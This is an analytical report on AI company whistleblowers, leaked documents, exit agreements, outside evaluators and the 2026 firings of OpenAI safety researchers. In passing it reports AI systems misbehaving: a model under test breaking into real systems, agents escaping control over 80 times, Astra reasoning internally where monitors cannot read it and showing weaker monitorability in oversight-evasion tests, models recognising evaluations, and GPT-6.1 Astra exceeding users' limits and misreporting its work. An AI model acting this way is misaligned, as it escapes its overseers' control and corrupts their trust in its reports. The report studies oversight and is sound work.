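*OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter that 20 Democratic members of the House of Representatives sent to Altman on 29 October. According to the letter, two employees told executives months before the attack that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time.

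The lawmakers took this account from the New York Times, so it reached Constantin's readers at third hand, without the employees' exact words or the executives' full answer. OpenAI had written to one of the lawmakers, Greg Casar, about the incident on 31 August, but according to the lawmakers' letter, the company did not mention the warnings. The lawmakers gave OpenAI until 13 November to answer their new questions.

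Before the attack, OpenAI had given the Future of Life Institute a more reassuring description of its monitoring. In a survey answer, it said a system based on one of its most capable reasoning models checked the work of AI agents across "all standard internal coding agent deployments". The two employees were worried about models under test, and the attack came from a test. OpenAI's answer and the employees' concerns could therefore both be accurate, but an outsider who read only the answer would have had no reason to ask about models under test.

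OpenAI later ran new monitors on a replay of the incident and said the monitors flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. This suggests that better monitoring could have prevented the attack, as the two employees' warning implied. But OpenAI built these monitors after it knew what had happened. A fairer trial would also count false alarms, because staff who receive too many will start to ignore them.

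It isn't clear whether the two employees used OpenAI's formal channel, or whether that would have helped. Compliance can classify a question like how fast to test a model as a business decision, as long as the right executives are making it with enough information. The executives had the information in this case because the employees had just given it to them. If Compliance checked only whether the executives knew about the risk, it would have found nothing wrong.

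After the attack, OpenAI agreed to let METR investigate, but people inside the company disagreed about the scope. According to the Wall Street Journal article in Hindustan Times, Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice-president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from seeing the company's intellectual property. Korbak said he had raised concerns that METR would get too little access. OpenAI settled on a limited inquiry. METR hired Ryan Greenblatt, then the chief scientist of the nonprofit Redwood Research, to help interpret the logs.

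OpenAI, METR and Redwood published reports on 26 August. METR's findings caused national alarm and helped prompt Coxon to resign from Anthropic. Outsiders with limited access had drawn far more attention to the weakness than two insiders had in private. But the outsiders had the advantage of describing an attack that had already happened, while the insiders could only warn about a possible one.

### Outside evaluators with inside access

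Without having to leak, employees like those two could describe a problem to an embedded evaluator, an outsider with technical knowledge and no place in the company's chain of command. If the evaluator was always asking questions, managers would also find it harder to tell who had raised a concern.

In October 2026, Anthropic announced the more detailed of the two companies' arrangements. It agreed to give METR's staff what it called "employee-like access", including computers, office space and internal tools. It also said that its employees should share information with METR, except for certain categories. This instruction may matter more than the office space, because an employee who answers METR's questions is now doing what the company asked.

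OpenAI disclosed later that month that it had run a pilot in which researchers from METR and Redwood worked inside the company to assess its safety systems. The pilot was already under way when OpenAI answered the Future of Life Institute's survey, where it described the pilot as a long-term, regularly repeated assessment of the risks from models that do AI research or escape human control. OpenAI also said in October that it would soon announce ongoing collaborations with several outside organisations.

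OpenAI's staff have been less certain about what they may say. The company authorised Balesni to discuss his proposal with Greenblatt, and Korbak was officially working with METR, but OpenAI later objected to their use of Signal, which it had not approved. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* lists using unapproved communication channels as misconduct. An employee could therefore break the rules by holding an authorised conversation on an unapproved app. Korbak has called for companies to write clear rules on how staff can deal with auditors.

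Companies also limit what evaluators can publish. METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings from the pilot. In its survey answers, OpenAI said that outside testers need its approval to publish pre-release results because they may contain confidential information. It cited an earlier report in which METR said that OpenAI's review had not changed METR's conclusions. That is reassuring about the earlier report, but readers can't judge how important the redacted material is.

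METR depends on the companies mostly for access. OpenAI says it has no financial ties to METR, though it gives outside testers free credits to run its models. METR's staff is also small for the amount of work on offer. OpenAI told the institute that METR had chosen not to evaluate GPT-5.5 directly, partly because METR lacked the capacity and was already committed to the pilot.

The most serious restriction may be Anthropic's refusal to share model architectures. An Anthropic researcher could presumably warn METR that a planned model would be hard to monitor. But METR would have to judge the warning without seeing the design, and the managers who had approved the design could say that METR didn't understand it.

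## What have AI company insiders disclosed, and what did it change?

AI company insiders who went public between 2024 and 2026 got some contracts rewritten and started several public arguments about safety. None is known to have stopped a hidden project. Their clearest success involved an OpenAI contract that few people outside the company had seen.

### The agreement that departing staff couldn't mention

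Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, reported for Vox that OpenAI's exit agreement banned former employees from ever criticising the company. Even acknowledging that the agreement existed was a breach. Anyone who refused to sign or later broke the terms could lose all their vested equity. Confidentiality agreements are common in Silicon Valley, but it is unusual for a company to threaten to take away equity that an employee has already earned.

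An agreement that bars people from revealing it exists stays secret only as long as everyone who sees it keeps quiet. Kokotajlo, who had spent two years at OpenAI, refused to sign. When he announced his resignation on LessWrong in April 2024, he didn't mention the agreement. The following month, a user suggested in *simeon_c's Shortform* that donors reward him for refusing. When someone asked how much he had given up, Kokotajlo replied that it was probably at least 85% of his family's net worth. News outlets put the sum at $1.7 million to $2 million, according to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*. Losing that much would have left the family with roughly $300,000 to $350,000. He said he wanted to remain able to criticise OpenAI, though he wasn't yet sure what he would say. The confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining still applied, so he could give his opinion of the company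 but not reveal its secrets.

Piper's article appeared on 17 May. She later said that OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours. A spokesperson told her that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Her sources thought this was a change of policy. The next day Altman apologised, saying he hadn't known about the equity provision and that the company was already rewriting the paperwork.

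On 22 May Vox published a second article, based on hundreds of pages of leaked documents. In April 2023, Altman had signed the papers of the company that held OpenAI's equity, and they contained several clauses that let it take shares back. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had signed a letter telling a departing employee to sign a release within 60 days or lose their shares. In two cases, the exit documents expired after only seven days.

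One former employee had consulted a lawyer instead of signing. OpenAI then stopped threatening to cancel his equity and told him he wouldn't be able to sell it. Staff at a private company often have to wait for a sale the company arranges, so he could have owned valuable shares for years without being able to sell them. OpenAI could also have said truthfully that it had never taken anyone's shares away.

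Altman and other executives answered questions about the agreement at a staff meeting that same day, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees to say that it would not cancel their equity. Five days earlier, Altman's first apology had left it to those who were worried to contact him. The company also removed non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and released former staff from existing ones, unless the promise not to criticise was mutual.

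OpenAI might eventually have changed the wording for future leavers without the disclosures, since Altman and Kwon both said that staff had spotted the problem about a month before the first article. But the disclosures almost certainly caused the general release for former staff, which was missing from Altman's first statement and came after the second article. Kokotajlo's refusal started the process, but other former employees gave Piper the documents that undermined Altman's apology, and current staff pressed the executives for answers.

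It is harder to tell how many people the release reached. AIWI counts five former employees who have said publicly that OpenAI released them, while more than 500 may have signed. The others may not have announced it. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a LessWrong post, compares the problem to secret government demands for customer data. Some internet companies publish a statement that they have never received such a demand, and delete the statement if they receive one. Former employees who are free to talk about their agreements can likewise say so, but when someone says nothing, outsiders can't tell whether a contract is the reason.

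The reversal also seems to have spread to a competitor. In July 2024, after a public discussion of similar terms in Anthropic's severance agreements, its co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company had been removing them since 1 June and would not enforce the old ones. That date was two weeks after Piper's first article. The timing suggests that a leak at one AI company can change contracts at another, much as Kieber's disc affected banks that had lost no data, though Anthropic may have had its own reasons.

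### Four requests from thirteen insiders

Piper's Vox story also led Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, to approach Kokotajlo. Lessig represented, without charge, the insiders who signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a letter published on 4 June 2024. Six of the thirteen signatories were anonymous, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of an AI company to sign by name.

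The signatories asked AI companies to make four commitments:

1. Don't ban criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding equity or other benefits that people have already earned.
2. Provide an anonymous way for current and former staff to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
3. Support open criticism, including in public, as long as it protects trade secrets.
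4. Don't retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The fourth request is the most demanding, because a company that agrees to it gives up the right to punish some leaks. The signatories accepted that employees should try an adequate anonymous channel first, once one exists, but wanted them to remain free to go to the public until then.

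The letter argued that companies know far more about the dangers of their systems than they are required to disclose, and that ordinary whistleblower laws don't help when the dangerous conduct is legal. It revealed no hidden test result or project. OpenAI had conceded most of the first request before the letter appeared. A company spokesperson responded to the letter by welcoming debate and pointing to OpenAI's existing Integrity Line. Google didn't respond to reporters.

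In October 2024 OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns, which it said it had "long had". The letter may have encouraged the company to publish it, but by then OpenAI also faced pressure from Congress and a complaint at the SEC.

### A complaint with no public result

The open letter's signatories could only ask companies for commitments, but the SEC can fine companies. On 1 July 2024 a lawyer for anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers wrote to the SEC's chairman, Gary Gensler, about a complaint they had filed. The *Washington Post* obtained the lawyer's letter from a source in Congress and published a report about it on 13 July.

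KKC's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), a press release from the whistleblowers' law firm, lists four alleged violations. The lawyers alleged that OpenAI required staff to get its consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, that its non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC, and that it required staff to keep unlawful agreements confidential. They also alleged that OpenAI made employees waive the rewards Congress had created for whistleblowers. If Dyck and colleagues are right that such rewards make employees much more likely to expose fraud, this waiver could have kept people silent even without a threat.

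The lawyers asked the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract with a non-disclosure agreement, fine the company for the improper ones, and make it tell past and present staff about their rights. They also wanted the SEC to order OpenAI to correct its culture of secrecy. There is still no public record of whether the SEC did any of this.

Congress responded more visibly. NDTV reported that five senators wrote to Altman in July, and that Kwon promised in reply that OpenAI wouldn't enforce non-disparagement agreements, with some exceptions. On 1 August, Republican senator Grassley (2024) asked how many times since 2023 employees had requested permission to disclose information to federal authorities, and whether OpenAI had granted it. A full answer would show whether the consent rule had blocked anyone.

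OpenAI now states in its published policy that employees may report to agencies such as the SEC. This statement, which came about three months after the complaint became public, addresses the consent allegation on paper. The complaint probably did more to prompt it than the open letter did, because it raised the possibility that the missing permission might be illegal.

Grassley's letter also drew on another disclosure, about GPT-4o. In July 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI employees said the company had "squeezed" the model's safety testing to meet a launch date in May. The public had already been using the model for two months, so the employees could embarrass OpenAI but couldn't affect the decision to release it.

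### Resigning without naming a hidden danger

Two researchers resigned publicly in February 2026, with little apparent effect on their employers. On 9 February Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, published a farewell letter warning that "the world is in peril". He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, but didn't identify any action that had fallen short. The same week, Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI and wrote in a *New York Times* essay that she had "deep reservations" about the company's advertising strategy and was concerned about ChatGPT's potential to manipulate its users.

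Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) grouped Hitzig and Sharma with two xAI co-founders who had quit that week, as part of a wave of resignations, but reported no safety complaint from the co-founders. Hitzig at least gave readers a specific practice to oppose. But neither she nor Sharma exposed anything a regulator could investigate, and there is no public sign that either company changed course because of them.

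### A leak about how Astra thinks

The most technical disclosure came on 1 September 2026, in The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns*. According to Perfil's *OpenAI despidió a tres investigadores* (2026), the report relied on one person familiar with GPT-6 Astra's development, who said that OpenAI had used a technique called recurrent depth. The term usually means that a model runs the same layers of its network several times before producing the next word. The model can then do more reasoning internally, where nobody can read it, and less in its written chain of thought. The person said the technique might improve Astra's performance but make its reasoning harder to oversee.

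OpenAI launched Astra two days later. The company acknowledged that the model was harder to monitor in tests of whether it could evade oversight, and called this decline in monitorability serious, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). It added that Astra still seemed to struggle to hide the reasoning it needed for complex tasks.

Two days is very little time to design, run and write up a set of tests, so OpenAI had probably done the work before the leak and may have planned to publish it anyway. The leak mainly affected what people asked about at the launch. On 4 September, Semafor's *OpenAI’s new Astra model has private thoughts* (2026) connected the reduced oversight to fears of losing control of AI, and to the attack on Hugging Face that summer.

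The leak was also weaker evidence than OpenAI's own tests. It came from one unnamed person, Pachocki disputed the report, and outsiders can't inspect Astra's design. The tests show that monitoring got worse, but not whether recurrent depth was the reason.

No public evidence shows that OpenAI redesigned Astra or delayed its release because of the leak. According to Hindustan Times, the company's research leaders have since said that keeping frontier models monitorable "requires an industrywide commitment, including from OpenAI". That could become important if other companies agree to specific terms, but the statement doesn't rule out any design.

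### Why Coxon's warning spread

Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, five days after Astra's launch. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Yet he told Axios he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He feared it would do so later, because companies under pressure to race have to cut corners.

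Coxon came closest to disclosing inside information when he described what his colleagues believed and what they saw at work. He said it was now "just a daily fact" of the job that models recognise when someone is testing them. Even this wasn't a secret, and AI executives had been warning of human extinction for years. Many people had dismissed those warnings as marketing, but Coxon's was harder to dismiss that way because he had left Anthropic before his shares vested. He still owned equity in OpenAI, where he had worked before, but a warning that frightened investors could only reduce its value.

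Huamani (2026) reports in *‘Gambling with our lives’* that two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with Coxon. Their support made it harder to treat him as one disaffected researcher. Seniority doesn't seem to explain the attention he received, since Sharma had led a team at the same company and Coxon had worked there for only four months. But Coxon's accusation was much plainer than Sharma's, and it came after a summer in which both OpenAI and Anthropic admitted that their models had broken into real computer systems.

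The day after Coxon's post, Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with it and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Sanders had already called for AI regulation, so Coxon gave him an occasion to act but probably didn't change his mind.

The companies were also under other pressures. Both had paused some evaluations after the break-ins, and more than a thousand AI company employees had signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July. Both were preparing to go public and competing fiercely with each other, and the Trump administration wanted American companies to beat China. Anthropic had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension".

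Later in September, Altman and Amodei called for a slower pace of development. Coxon may have affected the timing or tone of those calls, but both companies had moved towards that position before he resigned, so he can't take most of the credit. Nobody has shown that his post slowed a particular training run.

### The bill that Anthropic was circulating

In autumn 2026 somebody leaked a draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had been promoting privately. The leak embarrassed the company because it presents itself as the AI developer that wants regulation. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, described the bill's terms in a highly critical commentary.

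Under the draft, the federal government could halt the training of a model only if the Commerce Secretary personally approved a detailed case and took it to one federal court in Washington. The government would have to prove that the risk was imminent, explain how the model could cause a catastrophe, and show that no milder measure would work. The judge would not have to defer to the regulator's opinion. An order would last 45 days, and the government would have to prove the whole case again for each renewal, so it would have to win nine times to stop a project for a year.

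The draft would also have prevented states from requiring AI companies to publish safety plans, obtain independent evaluations or report incidents, which would have overridden much of the AI legislation in California, Illinois and New York. Another clause listed the states' power to halt a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Wiblin suspects the drafters meant to abolish that power, but he notes that the clause wasn't connected to the part of the bill that overrides state law, so the states would have kept the power under the draft as written.

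Wiblin accepts that Anthropic had reason to fear giving the executive branch broad discretion, because several people in the Trump administration were hostile to the company and might have used the power to extract political concessions. But he argues that Anthropic could have protected itself by leaving the power with the states or letting state attorneys general go to the same court. His strongest point is that the draft would make it harder to stop a competitor more reckless than Anthropic.

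Anthropic's head of federal affairs published a long defence, and Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the matter better, which he attributed to poor communication. Anthropic then promised to rewrite the part that overrides state law. According to Wiblin, the new version would let states set standards for evaluators and regulate kill switches, but not halt a model.

The leak very probably caused this promise, because the public couldn't have objected to a draft it hadn't seen. It's less certain that the leaker was an insider. Anthropic had been showing the draft to people outside the company, so the leaker could have been someone in Washington.

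### Which disclosures changed something?

| Disclosure | Clearest change afterwards | How soon | Did the disclosure cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's exit agreements | Contract: clause dropped, most former staff released | 6 days | Very probably |
| "Right to Warn" | Policy: OpenAI published its reporting rules | 4 months | Possibly |
| Complaint to the SEC | Policy: the published rules mention the right to go to the SEC | 3 months | Probably in part |
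| Sharma and Hitzig | None known | – | – |
| Astra's design | Debate: attention to reasoning that humans can't read | Days | Largely |
| Coxon's resignation | Debate: huge audience, a senator's promised bill | 1 day | Partly |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Policy: a promise to rewrite part of the draft | Within weeks | Very probably |

The two clearest reversals both involved a document. People could see without technical training that OpenAI had threatened people's shares, or that Anthropic's bill would override state laws, and neither company could plausibly deny what it had written. Each could also fix the problem without waiting for a competitor or a government. OpenAI lost little by dropping a clause that it claimed never to have enforced, and Anthropic only had to promise a new draft. A company would lose far more by giving up a technique that makes its flagship model more capable.

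Staff opinion probably helped in both cases. Wiblin argues that AI companies respond to public criticism partly because they fear that employees will decide they work for the wrong side, making talent harder to keep and hire. If so, disclosures should work best when the company's staff find the conduct indefensible. OpenAI's employees were angry about the exit agreements, which threatened their money. They were less likely to unite against a model design, since even the safety experts among them disagreed about how dangerous it was.

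The closest thing to a leak about a hidden AI project came in November 2023, the week OpenAI's board fired Altman. According to Futurism's *OpenAI Fires Researchers for Leaking Information*, insiders claimed that the board had acted because it feared a powerful secret model called Q*. The claim made Q* famous, but there is no public evidence that OpenAI stopped work on it.

OpenAI dropped the release of one model in autumn 2026, after its own tests. Bell reports in *OpenAI fires researchers who 'mishandled sensitive information'* that GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for launch in October, didn't reliably stay within users' limits or report accurately on its work. Those faults were different from the problem in the September leak. The public argument over the first Astra may have made OpenAI more reluctant to release a flawed successor, though its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, attributed the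 decision to the company's high standard for public releases.

Public records probably omit the cases where the threat of disclosure worked best. An executive who cancelled a secret training run for fear of a leak would have no reason to announce it, and staff who had never heard of the plan couldn't report its cancellation.

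## What happens to AI company staff who speak up or are suspected of leaking?

OpenAI fired three safety researchers at the end of its search for the source of the Astra story, but it hasn't publicly accused any of them of being the source. Outsiders know more about this case than about any similar one at an AI company, but they still can't tell whether OpenAI punished people for speaking up or enforced a rule it needed. Similar doubt remains about two earlier disputes at the company.

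### From a news story to three dismissals

Within weeks of The Information's 1 September 2026 report, an OpenAI official told staff that the company was investigating the leak. According to the Wall Street Journal account in Hindustan Times, the security team called in several employees, including Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, and asked those three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Ryan Greenblatt, who had helped METR with its Hugging Face inquiry, as the suspected leaker. They asked to see the researchers' Signal chats with him.

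Some of the researchers had set those chats to delete messages automatically, which Korbak calls a "basic security best practice" throughout Silicon Valley. But with those messages gone, nobody could use the phones to prove whether the researchers had leaked information. Greenblatt denies leaking any confidential information to The Information.

About a week later, OpenAI summoned the three to simultaneous 2 p.m. meetings and fired them. Korbak says the head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and a security guard took his badge and walked him out (Forlini 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). The Wall Street Journal first reported the firings on 1 October.

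The researchers say OpenAI never told them in writing what information they had mishandled. Korbak says the company told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, but not which messages it objected to. According to Huo, Balesni says the company complained in his exit call that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to imply that he had leaked its intellectual property.

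OpenAI gave Wang a different reason, that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says the company gave her the access for recruiting and that she asked to have it removed nearly a year before she was dismissed. The IT department didn't act, and her phone's mail app mixed the two inboxes. In September she opened a sensitive email by mistake and, she says, told the executive within minutes. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself but didn't say what it did object to.

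Korbak, Wang and Balesni then wrote to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI. In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they deny leaking the Astra story and say they don't know who did. They argue that they had no motive, because the story undermined their efforts to get AI companies to agree limits on designs that humans can't monitor. That is plausible, though another opponent of such designs might have thought publicity would help. They also mention rumours at OpenAI about a board-level memo that somebody had shared. They say the company never raised this with them, so they had no chance to answer it.

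On 7 October an OpenAI research leader told staff in a memo that the company "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations to admit outside auditors, keep models monitorable and protect open discussion with outside researchers. The three posted their letter the next day. On 9 October OpenAI's research leaders said in a public reply, reprinted by Financial Express, that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter described. They added that OpenAI had never fired anyone for raising concerns and would remain "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. The company told NPR that each of the three had broken its policies more than once.

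The two sides seem to agree on the order of events, but they disagree about what the researchers did and why they lost their jobs.

| Question | The researchers | OpenAI | Not public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did they leak the Astra story? | No | No public accusation | Who did |
| Did they use unapproved channels? | Korbak used Signal, and says he followed the policies of the time | Yes, but this wasn't the only reason | Which chats it objected to |
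| Did they give outsiders confidential information? | Never | They mishandled sensitive information | What information, and who received it |
| Did Wang misuse an executive's email? | She opened one message by accident | The access itself was not the problem | What the problem was |
| Why did OpenAI fire them? | For safety work and contact with outsiders | For repeated violations and a breach of trust | The evidence |

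### Questions from Congress and a suit from California

On 29 October, Greg Casar of Texas and 19 other House Democrats sent OpenAI a letter about the firings and the earlier warnings about monitoring. They asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them. They also asked whether the company had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups and oversight bodies. According to Constantin, the letter contained 11 sets of questions and a request that Sam Altman promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. The lawmakers called the three "apparent whistleblowers", which takes the researchers' side on the main point in dispute.

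OpenAI had until 13 November to answer and doesn't seem to have published a reply. Members of Congress can't compel one by letter. Representative Casar and dozens of colleagues had already written to OpenAI and Anthropic in August about their security lapses. Both companies sent some information, but neither sent what the lawmakers had asked for, according to Casar's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026).

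None of the three researchers appears to have sued. California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack and the company's safety claims, not over the dismissals. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI gave him little in response to his subpoenas beyond published material and a few dozen redacted messages. It also says the company admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has tested these claims. In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), a company spokesman says that the suit singles out OpenAI over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that the company has engaged constructively with the state. If the complaint is accurate, even an official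 with subpoena power has struggled to get information that many OpenAI employees already have.

OpenAI has since set clearer rules for contact with outsiders, as Korbak had wanted, but they are strict. On the day California sued, the company signed agreements with four outside assessors, whom ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. If an employee OpenAI hasn't pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve the company before any substantive conversation, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. Such an employee therefore can't use this route to raise a concern discreetly. Apollo also can't publish what staff tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo may say when OpenAI has refused to confirm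 something, as thezvi explains in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

All three fired researchers said these terms fell short of the "employee-like access" Altman had promised in September. OpenAI says the industry has no standard for such arrangements yet and that it expects to deepen them.

The dismissals didn't stop insiders from talking to the press. In late November, Axios cited more than two dozen sources for a story about dangerous unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models*. The dismissals may still have deterred others, but nobody knows how many people refused to speak. Some of the sources may have gone to a reporter because they no longer trusted the approved channels. If so, OpenAI would have made leaks more likely by punishing conversations it could at least investigate.

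### Two earlier dismissals at OpenAI

In April 2024 OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on controlling AI systems smarter than humans, for allegedly leaking information. That June he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had written an internal memo warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its most important secrets. He said he sent the memo to some board members after a serious security incident, and the company gave him a formal warning.

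The alleged leak was a separate document about preparing for advanced AI, which Aschenbrenner had shown to three outside researchers for comments. He said he had removed anything sensitive first. According to him, when he asked what had been confidential, the company pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He also said OpenAI told him the security memo was a major reason it was firing him instead of giving him another warning. OpenAI told the *New York Times* that his concerns had not led to his departure and that it disagreed with his description of its security.

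Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the AI newsletter thezvi, finds Aschenbrenner's account credible. He notes that OpenAI gave Aschenbrenner a specific reason and looked worse for it, and he suspects this may have influenced how the company handled the 2026 dismissals. A company has an incentive to give vague explanations if detailed ones draw more criticism.

Aschenbrenner and Balesni each say they removed the secrets from a document before showing it to outsiders. Staff who do this in good faith can still make mistakes, because a detail that seems harmless to them may be useful to a competitor. But even the most careful staff aren't protected if the company can decide afterwards that an ordinary sentence was confidential.

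In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a planned "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT produce sexual content. She had also raised concerns about child safety, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI said that her departure was unrelated to the issues she had raised, and that it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee. She denies discriminating against him.

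The timing is weak evidence, though it looks suspicious, because a safety executive's job is to object to risky products. If she raises a serious objection every month or two, the company will be within weeks of one whenever it fires her, whatever the reason. To judge the case, an outsider would need to see the discrimination complaint, hear from witnesses and know how OpenAI had treated other managers who faced similar complaints. The male colleague also has a claim to privacy, which gives the company a proper reason to keep those records closed, whatever they contain.

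### Why retaliation looks like ordinary discipline

People who work on AI safety often handle sensitive information and talk to outsiders, so even a fair leak investigation may single them out. Suppose that 50 of a company's 1,000 employees are outspoken about safety. If the company fired three people at random, the chance that all three would be outspoken is about 1 in 8,500, so if all three were, retaliation would be the obvious explanation. Now suppose investigators look only at the 20 employees who regularly talk to outside safety groups, 15 of whom are outspoken. If they picked three of those 20 without considering their opinions, all three would be outspoken about 40% of the time.

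It would be more useful to know how OpenAI treated people who did the same things without criticising the company. If dozens of employees used Signal with outsiders and only the three critics lost their jobs, that would be strong evidence of retaliation. When almost everybody breaks a rule, managers can choose whom to punish. OpenAI's investigators also questioned other employees in September, but the company hasn't said what they found on those people's phones or what happened to them.

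Some public evidence supports OpenAI, which had tolerated a good deal of open dissent from these researchers. Before his dismissal, Korbak had posted that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that he was allowed to say so, and Balesni had written that AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. According to Korbak and colleagues, Wang was one of 394 OpenAI employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier", and the others evidently didn't all lose their jobs for it.

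Other evidence supports the researchers. OpenAI told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct, without linking the firings to METR, but Korbak says METR was the only reason the company gave him. If the rules were as clear as OpenAI claims, it could presumably have told each researcher which rule they had broken. The letter says OpenAI was still writing its policies for the Hugging Face inquiry while Korbak was working on the inquiry, which would make a good-faith mistake more likely.

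The critics also point to OpenAI's record. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion piece by three advocates for AI whistleblowers, argues that the public shouldn't take the company's word for what happened. It cites the late disclosure of the July attack and at least one other incident that OpenAI kept quiet for weeks until outside investigators found it. This record is a good reason to ask OpenAI for evidence, but it doesn't show what was in the deleted messages.

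A company with a strong case might still refuse to explain itself, because publicly accusing a former employee risks a lawsuit and describing a leaked secret means repeating some of it. But a company with no case would also have reason to stay silent. OpenAI could show its evidence privately to someone both sides trust, or at least to the researchers. Balesni has invited the company to write to them with any specific concerns, and predicted that it won't.

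Both explanations may be partly true. Managers tired of three persistent critics could have discovered a real breach and punished it more severely than the same breach by anyone else. In that case, the researchers did break OpenAI's rules, but they would still have their jobs if they had been less outspoken.

The search of personal phones may frighten even employees who believe OpenAI's account. A phone might hold messages to a lawyer, regulator or journalist about something unrelated to the leak. Nobody has reported that OpenAI read such messages, but an employee asked to hand over a phone has to think about everything on it. Refusing is also risky, because investigators may take it as a sign of guilt.

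### The case for strict secrecy

OpenAI had a legitimate reason to look for the source of the Astra story. A leak that warns the public about a dangerous design can also draw competitors' attention to it, and this story, if right, showed all of them that a leading company had found a particular technique worth using.

Aschenbrenner makes the fullest argument for tighter security in "Lock Down the Labs", a chapter of Situational Awareness, which he published two months after OpenAI fired him. He wants companies to protect their models' weights and what he calls algorithmic secrets. The weights are the numbers that make up a finished AI model, and a thief who copies them gets the result of all the money and computing power that went into training. Algorithmic secrets are the technical ideas behind better models. He estimates that stealing them could be worth as much to China as having 10 to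 100 times more computing power, whereas American restrictions on chip exports perhaps triple the cost of computing there.

These secrets are hard to protect because people carry them in their heads. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that thousands of people at AI companies had access to the most important ones, with hardly any background checks or internal barriers, and that a Chinese company could offer any of them $100 million to change sides. He thought only dozens of people needed to know the details of a given breakthrough, so companies could vet, separate and intensively monitor those people. He cited trading firms as proof that private companies can keep valuable secrets, even though an employee could destroy the firm's advantage in an hour's conversation with a competitor.

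His figures are rough guesses, and his description of security is more than two years old, but his argument doesn't depend on the exact numbers. He also argues that a lead of a year or two would let American developers slow down and make a powerful system safe, while a lead of a month or two would force them to race. He thinks the country should adopt strict security even though it might slow research by 10% and a company that adopted it alone would lose ground to its rivals.

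Aschenbrenner's historical model is nuclear fission research. In 1940 Leo Szilard and others persuaded the physicist Enrico Fermi not to publish measurements showing that graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists mismeasured graphite and chose scarce heavy water instead. Historians disagree about how much difference this made, and a halt in publication can itself reveal a secret, as Flerov's letter to Stalin shows. Still, publishing a single paper, which no one could have undone, might have corrected the German mistake.

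Aschenbrenner says he lost his job partly because he took a warning to the board. He also wants more secrecy than most AI companies had when he wrote. Someone can consistently believe that staff should never reveal a model's design to outsiders and that they should be able to tell directors when the company is guarding it badly.

### The unilateralist's curse

Even well-meaning insiders can cause harm if any one of them can disclose a secret alone. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this problem the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. They imagine a group of scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think the discovery is too dangerous to publish, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and soon the details are widely known. The person most optimistic about the result of disclosure decides for the whole group, and that person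 is likely to have made the largest error.

The effect grows with the number of people who know. Suppose a disclosure would do one unit of harm overall. Each insider estimates its value, and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one unit. A given insider will wrongly conclude that disclosure would do good 15.9% of the time. If ten insiders judge independently, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is:

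1 − (1 − 0.159)^10 ≈ 82%

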